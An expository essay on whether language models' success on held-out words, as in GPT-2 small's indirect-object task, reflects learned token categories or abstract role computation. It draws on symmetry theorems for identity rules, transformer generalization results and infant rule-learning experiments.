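# Learned token categories and abstract roles: what success on new words shows about a language model

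## Why success on new words has two explanations

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Researchers have long disputed how abstract that learning is. A model that handles a sentence pattern correctly may have learned something about the pattern itself, or only about the words that usually appear in it. Researchers often try to settle the question by testing the model on words they kept out of their data.

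GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as a human reader would. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI), after the grammatical term for the person who receives something. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they ran the model on 100,000 such sentences, which they generated by putting random names, places and objects into 15 templates. The model rated the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. An analyst might work out how the model does this from sentences about Mary, John and a hundred other people, and set Susan and Peter aside for a final check. If the model then completes "When Susan and Peter went to the store, Peter gave a drink to" with "Susan", it may be computing over givers and receivers in general. But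 it may instead be relying on the fact that Susan and Peter, though new to the analyst's data, are first names like all the others.

A *filler* is the word or token that occupies a slot, such as "Mary". A *role* is the slot itself, defined by its relations to the rest of the input regardless of which token fills it. Mary is the receiver here because John appears again as the giver. If the second "John" were changed to "Mary", John would be the receiver. A *category feature* is a property the model has learned to represent for a whole class of tokens, such as "is a first name". The word "Mary" keeps that feature in every sentence, even though its role varies.

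In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) use a task in which roles are defined almost entirely by repetition. The sequences follow the pattern ABA or ABB, with arbitrary tokens in place of A and B, and the third token's role depends only on which earlier token it repeats. In richer inputs, the analyst has to choose what counts as a role. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) considers several schemes for the letter sequence Q M Z C, under which Z is the third letter from the left, the second from the right, or the letter between M and C. Mary, likewise, is the receiver, the person named first and the person named only once. A claim that a model "uses roles" therefore needs to specify which roles.

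### Tokens, embeddings and attention heads

Models do not take in whole words as such. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare one several: a tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole and split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee", an example from Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*

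Each token has an *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) that the model learns during training and that is the same wherever the token appears. The model adds the embedding to a vector for the token's position, and each layer of the network then adds to the result. *Attention heads* do much of this adding, and GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each of its 12 layers. A head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at earlier positions, gives each earlier position a weight, and copies information from those with high weights. Any information in the vectors can affect these weights. If the embeddings of first names share a component, a head can learn to give high weights to "Mary", "John" and "Susan" and a low weight to "Lisbon".

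First names seem to share a learned category. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) used a clustering algorithm to sort the embeddings of all 50,265 tokens in RoBERTa-base, an open-source model, into 200 groups by closeness. The tokens nearest the centre of one group were Michael, John, Emily, Robert and David. Surnames formed a separate group, and so did cities. This shows that the model's embeddings contain information about these categories, but not whether any model uses that information to predict who gets the drink.

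The shared component arises during training. Embeddings start as random numbers, and each time a token occurs in the training text, the training procedure adjusts its vector to improve the prediction. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings receive similar adjustments, so their vectors drift together. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) derives this for models whose starting values are small. Early in training, the embeddings reflect only the simplest statistic, which is how often each output goes with a given token. Later they also reflect statistics that involve more of the context. Yao and colleagues find that in real text, these statistics already group related nouns by category. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows the same kind of grouping in a small setting, where the embeddings of animals and plants separated after training only on next-word prediction.

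Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, give a formula for one such statistic, which they call interchangeability. Leaving out a centring term, its value for two tokens *i* and *j* is

P(*i*) · P(*j*) · Σₖ P(*k* precedes *i*) · P(*k* precedes *j*)

where P(*i*) is the frequency of *i* in the corpus, P(*k* precedes *i*) is the share of occurrences of *i* that come directly after token *k*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. "Mary" and "Susan" both follow "Dear" and "aunt", so their sum is large. "Lisbon" mostly follows words like "in" and "to", and its sum with "Mary" is smaller. Im and colleagues prove that early in training this quantity is a building block of the weights that govern attention. Their model has no separate table of embeddings, so the result complements the work on embeddings and does not repeat it. Either way, ordinary training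 on ordinary text is enough to make first names alike inside the model.

### Lookup, category rule or role computation

On the *lookup* account, the model has stored what to do for each name, or for each pair of names, and has no general procedure. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports the kind of evidence that might support this account. The study trained a sparse autoencoder on IOI sentences with 16 names. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's internal vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For every name, the study found at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the receiver (a mean activation of 30 to 52) and nearly inactive when the same name was the giver (0 to 7). These features resemble a table with one entry per name, but they are equally compatible with a general procedure, because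 the study read the vector late in the network, at the position where the model is about to produce its answer. By then, any mechanism would have to represent the name it is going to output.

On the *category* account, the model has a general procedure that operates on first names. Wang and colleagues give three steps that suffice for the task: identify all the earlier names, remove those that occur twice, and output the one that remains. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still describes the task in these terms. Taken literally, the first step is a test of category, and a word that fails it never becomes a candidate. Mary and John both pass, so the choice between them depends on which name is repeated. Whether the circuit in GPT-2 small contains such a filter is an empirical question that the wording of the steps cannot settle.

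The *role* account has no filter. The model finds the two items that the opening clause introduces, identifies which one recurs as the giver, and outputs the other, whatever sort of item it is. This is close to what the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called an operation over variables. According to *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), such an operation must be definable without reference to the variable's current value, and it must apply the same transformation to every value. Adding "-ed" to a verb stem is an example, since it works on an invented verb as well as on "walk".

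The names Susan and Peter are not in the data, so a model that relies on a lookup over the names there should do no better than guess. A category rule would still work because both are first names, and a role computation would still work because it never depended on the names. Success therefore counts against the lookup but does not distinguish between the other two explanations.

### New to the analyst, familiar to the model

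A *held-out filler test* uses fillers absent from the data used to train or analyse the model. The new fillers usually come from the same category as the old ones. Such tests are standard in work on IOI. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside models, generated 40,000 sentences and built a private test set from names and objects absent from the public data. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) divided 216 names evenly between training and test, and also tested on a new template; GPT-2 small got about 91% of the test sentences right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) split 60,000 prompts by pairs of names. This is a weaker separation, because a name such as Mary can appear in both sets with different partners.

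These splits catch a method of analysis that has overfitted to particular names, as their designers intended. But they withhold names only from the method. GPT-2 small finished training before any of these researchers drew up a list of names, and its training text contained "Susan" and "Peter" many times.

*Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) makes the point about a different benchmark. Its training sentences use "hedgehog" only as part of a subject, and its test sentences use it as part of an object. This is a fair test for a model trained only on those sentences, but the training data of a model pretrained on a large part of the web almost certainly included "hedgehog" as an object. The design copies psychological experiments with nonsense words, and Kim and colleagues observe that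 such experiments rest on the critical assumption that participants have never encountered the word before.

The problem is worse than it looks for first names, because Wang and colleagues, Mueller and colleagues and many others use only names that are a single token, so that the positions in their sentences line up. Of the 497,583 first names that Nayeem and Rafiei took from the Florida voter register, only 23,095 are single tokens in at least one of 12 tokenizers, and only 4,052 (under 1%) are single tokens in all 12. Common names are far more likely to be single tokens. The names that an analyst can hold out are therefore largely those that appeared most often in the model's training data, and each already has its category feature.

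Success on held-out names rules out only a lookup table limited to the names in the analyst's data. A table with an entry for each name in the model's original training text would also pass the test, though such a table may be implausible for pairs of names, since 4,052 names form over eight million pairs.

### Where the two explanations part

The choice between a category rule and a role computation matters because people give models stock lists, program code and customer records, as well as sentences about Mary and John. Suppose a published analysis describes a circuit as one that "finds the receiver", and an engineer relies on that description for sentences like "When X14 and K90 came online, K90 sent a packet to". The circuit should still work if it computes roles, but if it only selects tokens from a learned category of names, nothing in this sentence qualifies, and the description is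 wrong for this input even though it passed every test on names. The description may also fail for some people's names, because names split into several tokens, like many foreign names, are different inputs from the names the analyst tested. In Nayeem and Rafiei's data, among the more frequent names, 47.2% of those associated with non-Hispanic white voters are single tokens in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with non-Hispanic Black voters.

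Such a failure can go unnoticed because a language model always produces some continuation. *To See the Unseen* (2026) describes a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that had learned to solve small logic problems and was then given a token absent from its training. The model often replaced the token with a familiar one when it appeared in the rules, and often left it out when it appeared in the facts. It then continued to an answer in the usual form, most often a wrong "no". This is a harsher test than a product code, whose pieces the model has at least seen, so it illustrates how a failure can stay hidden, not how often it will happen. Researchers may also miss such failures because, according to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), little work has tested circuits on prompts outside the format in which they were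 discovered, and those tests are often limited.

To separate the two accounts, a test has to break the link between the new fillers and the old ones, for example by using a *cross-category filler*, which comes from a category that never filled the slot before. "When Lisbon and Cairo went to the store, Cairo gave a drink to" replaces the first names with cities but keeps every relation of the original sentence. The sentence is odd because cities don't go to stores, and this oddness might make a model fail for reasons unrelated to how it finds receivers. A failure is therefore harder to interpret than a success.

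The other way is a *role swap*, in which a filler appears in a role that it did not hold in training, or two fillers exchange roles. Exchanging Mary and John shows little about GPT-2 small, because its training text included both names as giver and receiver. The test is more informative when each role had its own fillers during training, because a model could then do well in training just by learning which tokens belong to which role. Li and Webb train networks from scratch on data where some tokens appear only as A and others only as B, then swap the two groups at test time. A network that learned which tokens belong to which role will now give the wrong answer, while one that learned the rule can still apply it.

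## What each explanation predicts, test by test

Cross-category fillers and role swaps have a common form: a tester replaces some tokens with others and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. The ordinary held-out filler test has this form too, and one equation covers all of them:

*f*(π · *x*) = π · *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is a sentence and *f*(*x*) is the filler that the model gives as its answer. π is a relabelling, or permutation, that gives each filler a replacement no other filler shares. Applying π to the sentence, written π · *x*, replaces each filler wherever it occurs and leaves words such as "store" and "gave" alone. On the right-hand side, π replaces the model's original answer. If π turns Mary into Susan and John into Peter, a model that answers "Mary" to the first sentence satisfies the equation by answering "Susan" to the second. In some tasks the answer is a fixed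 label, such as "good" or "bad", which π leaves unchanged, so the condition becomes *f*(π · *x*) = *f*(*x*).

The category account and the role account differ on which relabellings satisfy the equation. A held-out filler test uses only relabellings that replace names with other names. If a model computes over roles, the equation must hold for every relabelling of the *admissible fillers*, which are all the tokens the claim about roles covers. If these include cities, the equation must hold when π replaces Mary with Lisbon. Swapping two fillers within a sentence is also a relabelling, which stays within one category for Mary and John but crosses categories for "nurse" and "chair".

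A model can satisfy the equation for every relabelling and still often be wrong, for example by always answering with the first filler in the sentence. But if a model that satisfies it is right about Mary and John, it is also right about every other pair in the set in the same sentence pattern, because some relabelling turns Mary and John into that pair.

### A category can be a gate or a proxy

A feature such as "is a first name" can affect the answer in two ways. In the first, *category as gate*, a rule applies only to tokens in one category, but the category does not determine which candidate is chosen. The three-step procedure for indirect object identification works this way if its first step does select names, since that step would select both Mary and John.

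Under *category as proxy*, the model uses a word's category to pick the answer, which works in training because each role always had its own category of filler. Suppose that in a model's training text people always act and objects are always acted on, as in "The nurse moved the chair". To say who or what did the moving, the model only has to find the person. This method will give the right answer for every training sentence and for any new sentence that puts a new person and a new object in the usual roles. Given "The chair hit the nurse", the model will wrongly answer that the nurse did the hitting.

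An invented vocabulary of 200 names and 200 towns shows how the tests separate these cases. Each sentence has the form "Ann met Bea, and Bea gave a gift to", with names or towns as fillers. The right answer is the filler that occurs only once, here "Ann". The order of the first two fillers varies, so position doesn't reveal the answer. Only 39,800 of the 400 × 399 = 159,600 ways to choose a receiver and a giver use two names, so a perfect score on names leaves about three quarters of the pairs untested.

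The percentages below are for four hypothetical models and follow from the models' definitions, not from measurements. The lookup model and the gate model were trained on pairs drawn from 100 of the names. The lookup model stored the answer for each pair. The gate model keeps only names as candidates, drops the one that occurs twice and outputs what is left. The proxy model was trained on sentences in which the recipient was always one of 100 names and the giver was always one of 100 towns, and it outputs whichever filler is a name. The role model was trained on either set and outputs the filler that occurs once. If a model's procedure yields no answer, the model guesses between the two fillers. Every column after the first uses only names and towns that were absent from every model's training data.

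| Model | Two seen names | Two held-out names | Two towns | Name receives, town gives | Town receives, name gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Category as gate | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Category as proxy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Role computation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gate model and the role model score the same on held-out names, and their scores differ only when the receiver is a town, whether the giver is a name or another town. The proxy model scores 100% on the usual held-out test, which uses a new name and a new town with names and towns in their old roles, but 0% when the roles are reversed. A score of 0% is more informative than 50%, because a model that merely failed to handle an unfamiliar arrangement would sometimes be right by luck.

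Swapping two fillers of the same category doesn't expose either model. If Ann and Bea change places, both still pass the gate. If one name is swapped for another in the proxy model's sentences, the receiver is still a name.

The gate model scores 100% on "name receives, town gives" without tracking who gave anything, because only the name passes the filter. A tester who tried mixed pairs only in this arrangement would wrongly conclude that the model computes roles. In the reversed arrangement, the name occurs twice, which rules out the only candidate, so the model has to guess. A stricter gate, which runs the rule only if both fillers are names, would score 50% in both arrangements, so mixed pairs also help show what kind of gate a model has.

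A real model is likely to combine these behaviors. Suppose that on mixed pairs it follows the roles in a share *r* of sentences, follows the category in a share *p*, and guesses in the remaining share *g*. If these shares are the same in both arrangements, its accuracy is *r* + *p* + *g*/2 in the familiar arrangement and *r* + *g*/2 in the reversed one, so the difference is *p*. A model that scores 95% in the familiar arrangement and 35% in the reversed one would then be following the category in 60% of sentences.

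### Why some networks cannot extend an identity rule

The table is based on the assumption that training could produce any of the four models, but for some networks it cannot produce the last one. The proof also uses relabelling, and it concerns two slots holding the same thing, which is one of the simplest relations between slots.

Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, consider a learner trained on two-letter words with ratings. Words such as AA and CC are rated good, words such as GA and EH are rated bad, and no training word contains Y or Z. Most people would presumably then accept YY and reject YZ. Let *L*(*D*, *w*) be the score a learning algorithm gives the word *w* after training on the data *D*, and let σ be a relabelling that swaps Y and Z in the second position only. It turns YY into YZ and leaves AA unchanged.

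The theorem has two assumptions. One is that σ leaves the training data unchanged, which is true here because no training word has Y or Z in second place. The other is that the algorithm is indifferent to σ: if someone relabels both the training data and the test word, the score stays the same. The proof is then one line:

*L*(*D*, YY) = *L*(σ(*D*), σ(YY)) = *L*(*D*, YZ)

The first step holds because the algorithm is indifferent, and the second because σ(*D*) = *D*. The learner gives YY and YZ the same score, so it has not learned the rule. For randomized algorithms, YY and YZ have the same average score.

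Tupper and Shahriari also trained networks on the 24 words from AA to XX and on 48 mismatched words, and averaged the scores over 40 runs. Each letter had its own input unit. Networks with one hidden layer scored AA near 1, YY and ZZ about 0.3, and mismatched words containing Y or Z about 0.3 to 0.5. Adding layers did not help.

Role computation is defined by one symmetry, and the failure in this theorem is caused by another. Under role computation, a word's rating stays the same when Y becomes Z throughout the word, which turns YY into ZZ. The learners in this theorem also give the same rating when Y becomes Z in only one position, which turns YY into YZ and destroys the repetition. They therefore treat Y in first place as no more related to Y in second place than to any other letter.

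Whether a network is invariant in this way depends on how its inputs represent the letters. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, prove this invariance for feed-forward networks under the following conditions. The network first multiplies the input vector *w* by a weight matrix *C*, and the input affects the result only through *Cw*. The weights start at random values whose distribution is unchanged by the relabelling, for example independent draws from one normal distribution. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on batches of examples, and any penalty on the size of *C* uses the sum of its squared entries. Finally, σ acts on the input vectors as a matrix *T* that preserves lengths and angles.

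The proof compares training on the original data with training on the relabelled data. Applying weights *C*′ to a relabelled input *Tw* gives the same result as applying *C*′*T* to the original input *w*. The original run's weights *C* and the product *C*′*T* start with the same distribution, and each training step keeps their distributions equal, so the final scores also have the same distribution in both runs.

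The condition on *T* holds when each letter has its own input unit, because swapping Y and Z then swaps two entries of the vector. It also holds for any other encoding in which the letters' vectors are perpendicular and of equal length. It can fail when the vectors overlap, and Brugiapaglia and colleagues report that networks with overlapping encodings generalized partly to new letters. A language model's embeddings of first names also overlap, so a network of this type might extend a rule from Mary to Susan because their vectors overlap, without having learned anything about roles.

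Brugiapaglia and colleagues state a similar theorem for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and apply the same weights to each item. The proof seems to have a gap, because its last step changes the weights for one letter but not the other, and a network that compares the two resulting vectors could still tell YY from YZ. Tupper and Shahriari mention weight sharing as one of the changes that can help. Recurrent networks have still done badly in practice. *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018) reports that feed-forward networks and three kinds of recurrent network failed to learn general identity rules. All of them could have represented such rules, but gradient descent did not find the rules until the researchers added a structure that explicitly models identity between inputs.

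### What transformers can learn about new symbols

Attention gives a transformer something close to such a structure, since it compares the vectors at different positions. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) prove in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* that this can be enough for a model to generalize on unseen symbols. They study *template tasks*, in which each example comes from a pattern with placeholders. The pattern αα might have the label +1 and αβ the label −1, where different Greek letters must stand for different tokens. A model generalizes on unseen symbols if its output is close to the right label for every string that fits a pattern, even when none of the string's tokens appeared in training.

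The theorem concerns a transformer with one layer, in the limit of infinite width. Training adjusts only the final set of weights, and all the others keep their random starting values. There are finitely many patterns, and no string fits two of them. The error on any matching string is then at most

*C* · √(log(1/δ)/*n*) + *C* · √(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−*cn*). Here *n* is the number of training examples, δ is a chance of failure that the analyst chooses, and *c* and *C* are constants that depend on the task and the model's settings. The diversity ρ measures how evenly the training data use the available tokens. It is 1 divided by the highest probability with which any one token turns up as a filler of a given pattern. If 100 names fill two slots evenly, each name appears in 2% of examples and ρ is 50. The error can approach zero only if both *n* and ρ grow.

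The proof uses a kernel, which measures how similar two strings are. In the limit of infinite width, the trained model labels a new string according to its similarity to each training string. For this transformer, similarity depends on which positions hold matching tokens, not on what the tokens are, so AA is exactly as similar to BB as CC is to DD. A new string CC therefore has nearly the same similarities to the training data as AA has and receives nearly the same label.

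This works only if strings from different patterns have different similarities. In a fully connected network, which has no attention, the similarity of two strings depends only on the number of positions where their tokens match. Neither AA nor BC shares a token with DD, so the network has no basis for giving them different labels. The transformer's similarity also depends on a table that records which positions *within* a string match. For AA, all four entries of the table are 1, while for BC only the two on the diagonal are.

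The guarantee depends on having many training examples, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that even a task with two patterns needed surprisingly many. They then added one trainable number to each attention head, which makes it easier for the head to detect that two positions hold the same token. This reduced the data needed by about a factor of ten on several tasks. Some heads in pretrained GPT-2 already have weights that resemble this change. The researchers suggest that this may explain why, in their experiment, pretrained GPT-2 learned to tell αβα from αββ better than a copy with random starting weights.

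The theorem covers tasks whose answer is a fixed label, but in the name task the answer is one of the fillers. Boix-Adserà and colleagues study the simplest task of that kind, in which the model has to repeat a single token. They prove that in a network with only an attention layer, the error on an unseen token does not fall at the start of training if the embeddings have enough dimensions. Learning to repeat A strengthens the weights in the direction of A's vector. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this barely helps the model repeat an unseen token D. Giving each attention head a second trainable number removes the problem.

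A model may therefore identify which slot holds the answer and still be unable to produce the token in it. This isn't a problem for "Lisbon", which GPT-2 small was trained to produce many times, but it complicates tests with tokens that a model never saw in training, whose vectors may also have become nearly identical.

Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, extend the positive result from predicting a number to choosing a class, and look more closely at what finite data do. They call a kernel *token-symmetric* if

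*K*(*x*, *x*′) = *K*(π · *x*, π · *x*′)

for every relabelling π, so that renaming all the tokens leaves the similarity of two strings unchanged. Their other main assumptions are that no string fits two patterns, that every pattern occurs with some probability, and that the matrix of similarities between patterns is positive definite, which ensures that the kernel can tell the patterns apart. They then compare the trained classifier with an ideal one that works directly on patterns and never sees a token. The two differ only because of *collisions*, which happen when two strings share a filler by accident or when a filler in one matches a fixed word in the other. For every pair of strings without a collision, token symmetry makes the actual similarity equal to the ideal one.

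The theorem bounds the gap between the two classifiers' scores on a string of new symbols by a quantity *B* computed from the collisions. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − *r* · e^(−*np*/8) − δ, where *r* is the number of patterns and *p* is the probability of the rarest one. If the ideal classifier is right by a margin larger than *B*, the trained classifier is right too. The proof is difficult mainly because this kind of classifier has no closed-form solution. Guan and Bradic instead rewrite the training problem to give each example a weight between 0 and 1, and then bound how far collisions can move these weights.

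With two slots and *m* equally likely symbols, two training strings share a filler with probability (4*m* − 6)/(*m*(*m* − 1)), which is about 4% for 100 names. Guan and Bradic construct data sets with the same ρ and the same number of collisions that lead to different generalization because the collisions fall in different places. In their experiments with one-layer transformers, a large fixed boost to token matching mattered most for telling αβα from αββ, and a boost to copying mattered most when the model had to output a symbol.

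Both theories show that a transformer can learn a rule that covers unseen tokens, but they assume tokens have no categories. Token symmetry requires "Mary" to be as similar to "Lisbon" as to "Susan", which is not true in a pretrained model. If the symmetry held only for swapping names with other names, the same argument would still cover new names but not towns. That guarantee would be no stronger than what a held-out filler test already checks.

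Categories also change what a model can learn from biased data. The theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues allows each pattern to have its own set of fillers. Names could always fill αα and towns always fill αβ in training, and the error would still approach zero, even for two matching towns. This is because names have nothing in common in this model. A learner that used category instead of pattern would have to associate each token with its label separately, and each token is rare. If all names share a component, a single weight on it can predict the label for every name. Training can create such a component, but both theories rule this out by training only the last set of weights. Experiments that train whole networks on words tied to roles are therefore needed to find out whether they learn the pattern or the category.

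### Whether a rule for names is still a rule over a variable

Someone might object that categories and roles are not really alternatives. A function that accepts only whole numbers still has a variable in it, and its rejection of the word "seven" doesn't show that it has memorised a table. Marcus's own example is also restricted, because the rule that adds "-ed" applies to verb stems and not to nouns. On this view, a circuit that accepts only names may still compute givers and receivers, using what programmers call a *typed* variable.

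The objection is right about gates if there is a rule behind the gate. It is wrong about proxies, because a function that takes a person and an object still has to determine which of them did what, and a proxy never does this. But success on held-out names does not show that there is a rule behind the gate, because the names may not have been new in the relevant sense.

Robert Hadley's (1994) grades of *systematicity* make this precise by ranking learners according to how far the sentences they can handle depart from their training sentences. A learner is weakly systematic if it handles new combinations of words, but only after training in which every word appeared in every position. It is quasi-systematic if it can also do this for sentences that have other sentences of the same structure embedded in them. It is strongly systematic if it handles words in positions where they never appeared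 in training. GPT-2 small has almost certainly seen the name Susan in both roles, so its success with that name is evidence only of weak systematicity. Evidence for a typed variable would come from a learner that had seen Susan only as a giver and then handled the name correctly as a receiver. Such a test stays within the category of names, so a gate would not block it.

*Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) makes a related distinction between new inputs inside a network's *training space* and new inputs outside it. The training space is roughly the set of inputs that combine feature values found in the training data. Marcus argues that people extend universal rules to unfamiliar cases, such as the rule that any name that can be the subject of a sentence can also be its object. The neural networks popular at the time could not learn to extend such rules outside their training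 space. In one of his examples, the learner has to copy strings of binary digits, and every training string ends in 0. When given 1111, people tend to answer 1111, but a standard network answers 1110 because it has only learned to put 0 in the last place. The string 1010 may also be new, but it lies inside the training space because each of its digits has occurred in that position before.

Whether a new filler lies outside the training space therefore depends on its features, not only on whether that exact word appeared in training. For a rule that depends on the feature "is a first name", Susan lies inside because its vector has the same component as Mary's, while Lisbon lies outside. Marcus introduced variables to explain generalization beyond the training space, but a model can succeed on held-out names without variables. The theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues counts against his claim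 as applied to transformers, at least for tasks with fixed labels, but it does not establish how a particular pretrained model handles names.

If a model passes Hadley's strong test within the category of names, we still need to find out how large the set of fillers is for which the equation *f*(π · *x*) = π · *f*(*x*) holds. "It computes the receiver among first names" and "it computes the receiver among any two tokens" are both claims about roles, but the second covers far more inputs. A tester can measure the scope by starting with first names and trying fillers that are less and less like them, such as surnames, towns and product codes.

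The comparison with typed variables may fail because a learned category can apply to a token more or less strongly, whereas a program's type check either accepts a value or rejects it. Florence, Sydney and Austin, for example, are both first names and cities. If accuracy declined gradually from Mary through Florence to Lisbon, the category would restrict the rule by degrees, and no single set of fillers would mark where the rule stops.

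## Infants, adults and animals given the same choice

Psychologists faced the same ambiguity when they studied what infants learn from a few minutes of invented speech. In 1999, Gary Marcus and three colleagues played 7-month-olds two minutes of synthesized three-syllable strings. Some infants heard an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". The researchers then tested every infant on both patterns with new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe".

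Infants can't say what they noticed, so the researchers measured looking time. A light flashed to one side while a nearby loudspeaker repeated a test string, until the infant looked away for two seconds or 15 seconds had passed. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer during strings that broke the pattern they had heard, averaging 9.0 seconds compared with 6.3 for strings that kept it. An infant who had memorized only particular syllables, or which syllable follows which, would have had no reason to prefer either kind of string.

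The new syllables still shared features with the old ones, just as Susan shares a feature with Mary. Consonants such as "g" and "l" are voiced (the vocal cords vibrate), while "t" and "f" are unvoiced. Three of the ABA training strings had the order voiced, unvoiced, voiced, and so did "wo fe wo". An infant who had learned only this order would also have found "wo fe fe" surprising. In a second experiment, Marcus and his colleagues therefore used only voiced consonants in training and varied voicing in the test. Again, 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern.

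A third experiment compared ABB with AAB. Both contain an immediate repetition, so noticing that some syllable repeats is not enough to tell them apart. All 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. They could have told the patterns apart by checking only whether the last two syllables matched. That rule is simpler than the whole pattern, but it still depends on how syllables relate, whatever the syllables are.

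### Later attempts to repeat the result

Many laboratories then ran variations of the experiment. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams, 2019) pooled 63 experiments on 1,318 infants. On average, infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern by about a quarter of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.40). The significant results clustered at very low p-values, which would be unlikely if they were all false positives selected for publication. This is evidence that some infants learned something in some of the experiments, but selective publication could still have inflated the average.

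Two large replications found no effect. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, tested 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories with the original recordings from the second experiment. The infants looked for 6.60 seconds at strings that broke the pattern and 6.52 seconds at strings that kept it, a gap of 0.08 seconds compared with 1.75 in the original. One laboratory failed to randomize the order of the test strings and another lost the last three trials for ten infants, but no single laboratory found a gap close to the original.

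In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025) tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories. They found strong statistical evidence for no effect, and neither age, exposure to several languages nor the experimental procedure made a significant difference. *Brief Report*, which followed 86 of these infants over six months, also reports no evidence of rule learning.

These results do not prove that infants cannot learn such rules. Looking time is an indirect measure, and in some experiments infants look longer at the familiar pattern than at the new one. If some infants in a group prefer what is new and others what is familiar, their preferences can cancel out. But a researcher who counts a preference in either direction as evidence of learning is more likely to mistake a chance result for learning. The original finding is now weak evidence about 7-month-olds, but the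 control for voicing is still a good model for testing whether a learner relies on shared features.

### Patterns of repetition and categories of words

In 2000, the psychologists Rebecca Gómez and LouAnn Gerken distinguished two forms of abstraction that discussions of rule learning often treat as one. *Pattern-based abstraction* concerns perceptible relations between the items in a string, such as the third syllable repeating the first. *Category-based abstraction* involves classes of items, as when an English speaker recognizes that "Birds eat seeds" and "Anna paints fences" both consist of a noun, a verb and another noun.

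A learner can immediately recognize a repetition pattern in any items they can perceive. Someone who hears "dax wug dax" for the first time can tell that it is ABA by comparing the first word with the third. To tell whether "dax wug blick" is noun, verb, noun, they would need to know each word's category already or get a clue from an ending or a neighboring word.

In an experiment with adults, also from 2000, Gómez and her colleagues had people study letter strings that followed hidden rules about which letter could come next. People who had studied strings with repeated letters could pick out strings that broke the rules, even when the test used different letters. Those who had studied strings without repetitions could do so only when the test used the same letters. A string without repetitions, such as MKPDGQ, gives no indication of which new letter corresponds to M.

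Infants can also generalize by category if the new words carry the category's shared feature. *A first step in form-based category abstraction by 12-month-old infants* reports that 12-month-olds formed two categories of invented words from a feature that the words in each category shared. They also learned which other words went with each category, even when 17% of the strings came from a second language with different pairings, but not when 33% did. An infant who extends such a pairing to a new word passes a held-out filler test by using a category feature.

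The name task in GPT-2 small can be solved by pattern-based abstraction, because the giver is the person whose name appears twice. The infant experiments therefore closely parallel that task. They are less informative about sentences such as "The nurse moved the chair", in which word order determines the roles and no noun repeats.

### When training fits a narrow rule and a broad one

Gerken (2005), in *Decisions, decisions*, noticed that some subsets of the syllable strings from the 1999 study fit more than one rule. One group of 9-month-olds heard "leledi", "wiwije", "jijili" and "dedewe", which share only the AAB pattern. Another group heard "leledi", "wiwidi", "jijidi" and "dededi", which also follow AAB but all end in "di". Half the infants in each group instead heard the same syllables arranged as ABA.

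The test strings used only new syllables, such as "kokoba" and "bakoba". The 16 infants who had heard varied endings listened for 13.5 seconds to the familiar pattern and 10.1 to the unfamiliar one. The 16 who had heard only the ending "di" listened for 10.7 and 10.2 seconds, not a reliable difference. Gerken then gave the "di" training to 16 more infants and tested them on strings that kept this syllable, such as "kokodi" and "podipo". These infants did distinguish the patterns, listening for 9.3 and 6.3 seconds. She concluded that infants trained on "di" had learned only where that syllable belongs.

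This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence also allows another. In the first experiment, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). In the second, "kokodi" ends in "di" but also begins with a repetition. An infant who had learned "two matching syllables, then di" would show no preference between "kokoba" and "bakoba" but would still prefer "kokodi" to "podipo". That infant would have learned a real repetition rule limited to words ending in "di", rather than just the ending. A test with "kopodi", which ends in "di" but has no repeated syllable, could have distinguished between these explanations.

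Every string in the "di" group fits both the narrow rule and the broad one, so more training of the same kind would not have helped. Only strings that satisfy one rule and break the other can show which rule the learner has.

A learner may still have good reason to choose the narrow rule. One explanation Gerken considers is that infants in effect compare how likely their input would be under each rule. If a speaker chose AAB strings at random with four equally common endings, the chance that four in a row would end in "di" would be (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256. If the rule requires "di", all four are certain to end that way. Each further string ending in "di" multiplies the odds in favor of the narrow rule by four.

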